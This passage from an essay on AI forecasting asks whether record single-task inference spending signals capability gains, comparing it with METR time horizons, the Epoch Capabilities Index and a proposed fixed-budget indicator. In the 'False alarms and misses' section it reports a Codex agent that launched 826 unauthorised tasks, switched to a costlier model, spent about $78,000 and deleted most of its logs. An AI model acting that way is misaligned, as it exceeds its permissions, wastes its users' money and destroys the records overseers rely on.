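The maximum also varies a lot by chance. Among 10,000 such tasks, the most expensive one has a 90% chance of costing between $22,000 and $336,000, a fifteenfold range. Even if people run the same number of tasks and spend in the same way two years in a row, the second year's maximum has a 26% chance of being at least double the first's. A doubling of the record is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

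Nobody seems to have measured α for inference spending. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) offers a rough clue. It reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day and the top 10% used more than $7,000. A Pareto distribution through those two points would have an α of about 0.65, so ten times as many tasks would raise the typical maximum 34-fold. However, these figures are daily totals per person, not costs per task. An α below 1 also can't hold for arbitrarily large sums, because it implies an infinite average.

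The same arithmetic helps to interpret the 325-fold rise in the known record, from $20,000 in February 2026 to $6.5 million in September. OpenAI's use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If the number of tasks worldwide had doubled that fast for seven months, the typical maximum would have risen 25-fold with an α of 1.5. The remaining factor of 13 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so somebody probably also became willing to spend more.

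A forecaster with access to providers' data could avoid much of this noise by tracking the share of tasks that cost more than, say, $100,000. That share does not rise just because people run more tasks.

### Larger tasks, better models or more money

The cost of a run on ordinary work is the product of three quantities:

cost = human hours needed × hourly wage × AI cost as a fraction of human cost.

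A record can rise because someone chose a longer task or because the fraction went up. A better model can also raise the record indirectly, by making longer tasks possible.

Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only when the fraction goes up. Its post illustrates the argument with invented data. In that illustration, an AI's cost rises in proportion to task length up to a certain point, and better models move that point to longer tasks. The post tentatively attributes most progress in 2025 to this shift, with the Mathematical Olympiad gold medals as a likely exception. Beyond that point, in fields where answers are easy to check, using eight times as much inference might double the length of the tasks a model can do. At that rate, spending a thousand times as much would allow tasks only ten times as long.

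Ord takes the opposing view in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of time horizon against cost. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length in human hours to get an hourly cost. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the human rate on the chart, for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending had driven part of the progress. Ord listed weaknesses in this evidence, including the small number of models and the possibility that METR's estimates of OpenAI's prices were too high.

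A more detailed analysis of METR's data, linked in the comments on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion. It used each model's successful runs on tasks near that model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Recent leading models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. Excluding runs that cost more than 1/32 of the human price barely slowed the trend, and horizons still doubled about every three months.

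Much of the disagreement comes from Ord's method. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget needed to reach the full horizon has to cover those tasks too. Ord divided that budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method a horizon in that range needs a budget of more than $10.

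The 3% estimate is better evidence about ordinary progress, because it uses the costs of individual runs and covers more models. However, it favours cheap runs because it counts only successes. Including failures raised the figure for some reasoning models but did not create an upward trend. Ord's figures are more relevant near a plateau, where someone who sets a spending record may well be working. Neither analysis includes runs that cost thousands of dollars.

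If the C compiler also cost 3% of what people would have charged, the equivalent human labour would be worth about $670,000. At $150 an hour, that is a little over two years of one engineer's time. This seems plausible for 100,000 lines of code, so February's record may reflect only the size of the task. For Navier–Stokes, the same calculation gives about 700 years of skilled work, which nobody can check. The method works only when someone can estimate how long a person would take to do the task.

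A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than task lengths do. The same check would work on a list of record expenditures if each entry included an estimate of how long the task would take a human.

### False alarms and misses

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to check the interface of a piece of software. According to Cross, the agent started 826 further tasks without permission, switched to a more expensive model and moved on to unrelated work. It used an estimated $78,000 of tokens and deleted most of its logs. The run cost nearly four times as much as the C compiler, so it would have set a new record by dollars alone, but it achieved nothing of note.

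Token counts would have been even more misleading. One group of 104 tasks logged about 148 billion tokens, more than the Navier–Stokes agents produced, but most of those tokens were probably the same text read repeatedly.

A list of records could exclude such accidents by counting only deliberate attempts at a stated goal. Attempts that fail should still count, so the list should have separate entries for the largest deliberate attempt and the largest verified success.

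The table compares the known spending records of 2026 with some of the year's new capabilities. It leaves out Anthropic's $100,000 search for cryptographic weaknesses, which may have been several tasks.

| Event (2026) | Inference cost | New spending record? | New capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones, April | At most 100 million tokens a run | No | Yes |
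| Unit-distance problem, May | Low | No | Yes |
| Runaway Codex agent, July | $78,000 (estimate) | Yes | No |
| Ten mathematics problems, August | Under $2,000 each, successes only | No | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes, September | $6.5 million or more (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
| 372 mathematics results, October | $100–1,000 each, successes only (estimate) | No | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Undisclosed | Unknown | Yes |
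| Zero Energy cyber range, December | About $50 for the quickest run | No | Yes |

Of the eight new capabilities, two came with a new spending record, five did not, and one is unknown. Even those two records gave no advance notice, because the public learned of the spending and the result together. Someone else might choose a different list, and mathematics is overrepresented in this one. But the spending record would look like a good predictor for 2026 only if the list left out most of the year's best-known results.

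Secret runs cause misses too, but cheap breakthroughs are the more serious problem for the indicator, because even complete disclosure would not help.

### What other indicators show first

METR's note on metrics sorts them by what the evaluator holds fixed. An ordinary benchmark fixes the spending and measures the score, while other metrics fix the score and measure the cost. Others measure the score at which further spending stops helping, or the gain from each additional dollar. Another group of metrics compares agents with people, including the time horizon, the expenditure horizon and the ratio of human to AI cost at the same score. Unlike the expenditure horizon, that ratio still works when agents outperform people at every budget.

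Record spending doesn't fit into this scheme because the task, the model and the score can all change between one record and the next. METR notes that new models seem to make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. That is a good reason to test models with large budgets, but a single large expenditure gives only one point on the curve of score against spending.

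| Indicator | What it can show early | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single-task expenditure | That a particular result is possible at a high price | Cheap breakthroughs and secret runs |
| Training compute | That a stronger model may be coming | Better algorithms and use of inference |
| Time horizon | Growth in the length of tasks agents can do | Abilities above the test's budget, and work that is hard to score |
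| Epoch Capabilities Index | A change in the general pace of progress | Single results and many practical skills |
| Cost at a fixed score | When an existing ability will become cheap | Anything no model can do yet |

Training compute can give the longest notice, since a developer has to secure the chips before it can train the model. But compute figures alone would not have shown the gain from reasoning. MIRI's analysis cites certain benchmarks on which a model without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size.

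The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. The blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double a horizon or cut it by more than half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

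*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer could check. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Record spending is also biased towards checkable work, because few people would spend millions on a task without a way to recognise success.

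The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it uses only benchmark scores, with no data on compute or spending. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

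A fair test needs a forecast that doesn't use spending, and this formula can supply one. Epoch AI found that the best ECI had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. If the best model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, where a is 0.21, the trend predicts 95% a year later. From the same starting score on WeirdML, where a is 0.08, it predicts 75%. A forecaster could write down such predictions today and compare them with predictions that use record spending.

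The ECI also reflected the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. OpenAI's expensive o3-preview run came in December. These dates overstate the other indicators' lead over record spending, because statisticians can date a change in trend only after several more models have come out. At the end of 2024, the o3-preview result may well have been the clearer sign that the trend had changed.

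A high ECI doesn't guarantee that a model is good at practical work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

The ECI and the time horizon are better starting points than record spending for forecasting general progress, because they draw on many tasks and change less by chance. Cost at a fixed score is the natural choice for predicting when an existing result will become affordable. Record spending is most useful when a forecaster wants to know whether a particular result is possible at all.

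### The hardest verified result at each budget

A better indicator would fix the budget and let task difficulty vary. For budgets of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, evaluators could report the longest task that any available model completes in at least half of its runs. They would choose the tasks in advance, check every result automatically and publish the failures.

This would extend Brown's proposed curves of performance against compute and reduce the problem AISI found with evaluations that use only one budget. Because the success rate must be at least 50%, one lucky run could not set a record. Buying more attempts at the same tasks would not raise the figure the way it raises a simple maximum.

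Running 20 tasks five times each with a $10,000 limit per run would cost a manageable $1 million per model at most, and the same runs would provide the results for smaller budgets. A $10 million limit would be far too expensive for independent evaluators, so developers would have to supply those results.

The indicator would probably underestimate what models can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled tests in which the evaluator reports the highest level of ability detected. Let y be the true level, ŷ the highest level detected and r the rate at which tests detect abilities along the scale. If r is constant, the probability of a shortfall greater than d is

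P(y − ŷ > d) = e^(−rd),

so the average shortfall is 1/r, ignoring the bottom end of the scale. Suppose evaluators expect two detections for each tenfold increase in task length. The average shortfall is then half an order of magnitude, or about threefold. If models advance into a range with few tasks, r falls and the shortfall grows. Evaluators would therefore have to keep adding tasks harder than any that models can yet do.

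One objection is that results at high budgets may add nothing to a forecast based on the trend at low budgets. If spending $10 always achieves what $1,000 did a year earlier, extending the $10 trend gives the same forecast for less money. Results at high budgets help only when that lag changes, or when someone wants to know about one particular task.

In AISI's cyber tests, the time horizon grew faster at the larger token budget than at the smaller one, which suggests that the gap can change. Extending the small-budget trend from its 2-hour horizon gives 69 hours after two years. If the small-budget horizon instead follows the large-budget one with a constant 13-month delay, it reaches 194 hours over the same period. The second forecast is almost three times the first, so evaluators could tell within two years which was closer.

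A harder objection is that a new model can improve results at every budget at once, as may have happened on Zero Energy. If evaluators had given the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a budget of $10,000 a run, they would have had no warning if it still failed, and at most the time between the two models' releases if it succeeded.

No choice of budgets fully answers this objection, because extra spending can't produce results beyond a model's plateau. But evaluators could at least use the indicator to measure how serious the problem is, by recording for each new result whether a model had achieved it at a higher budget before it became cheap. If, after a year or two, this was true of only a small minority of results, evaluators would do better to spend the money on testing new models earlier, including models that developers use internally before release.
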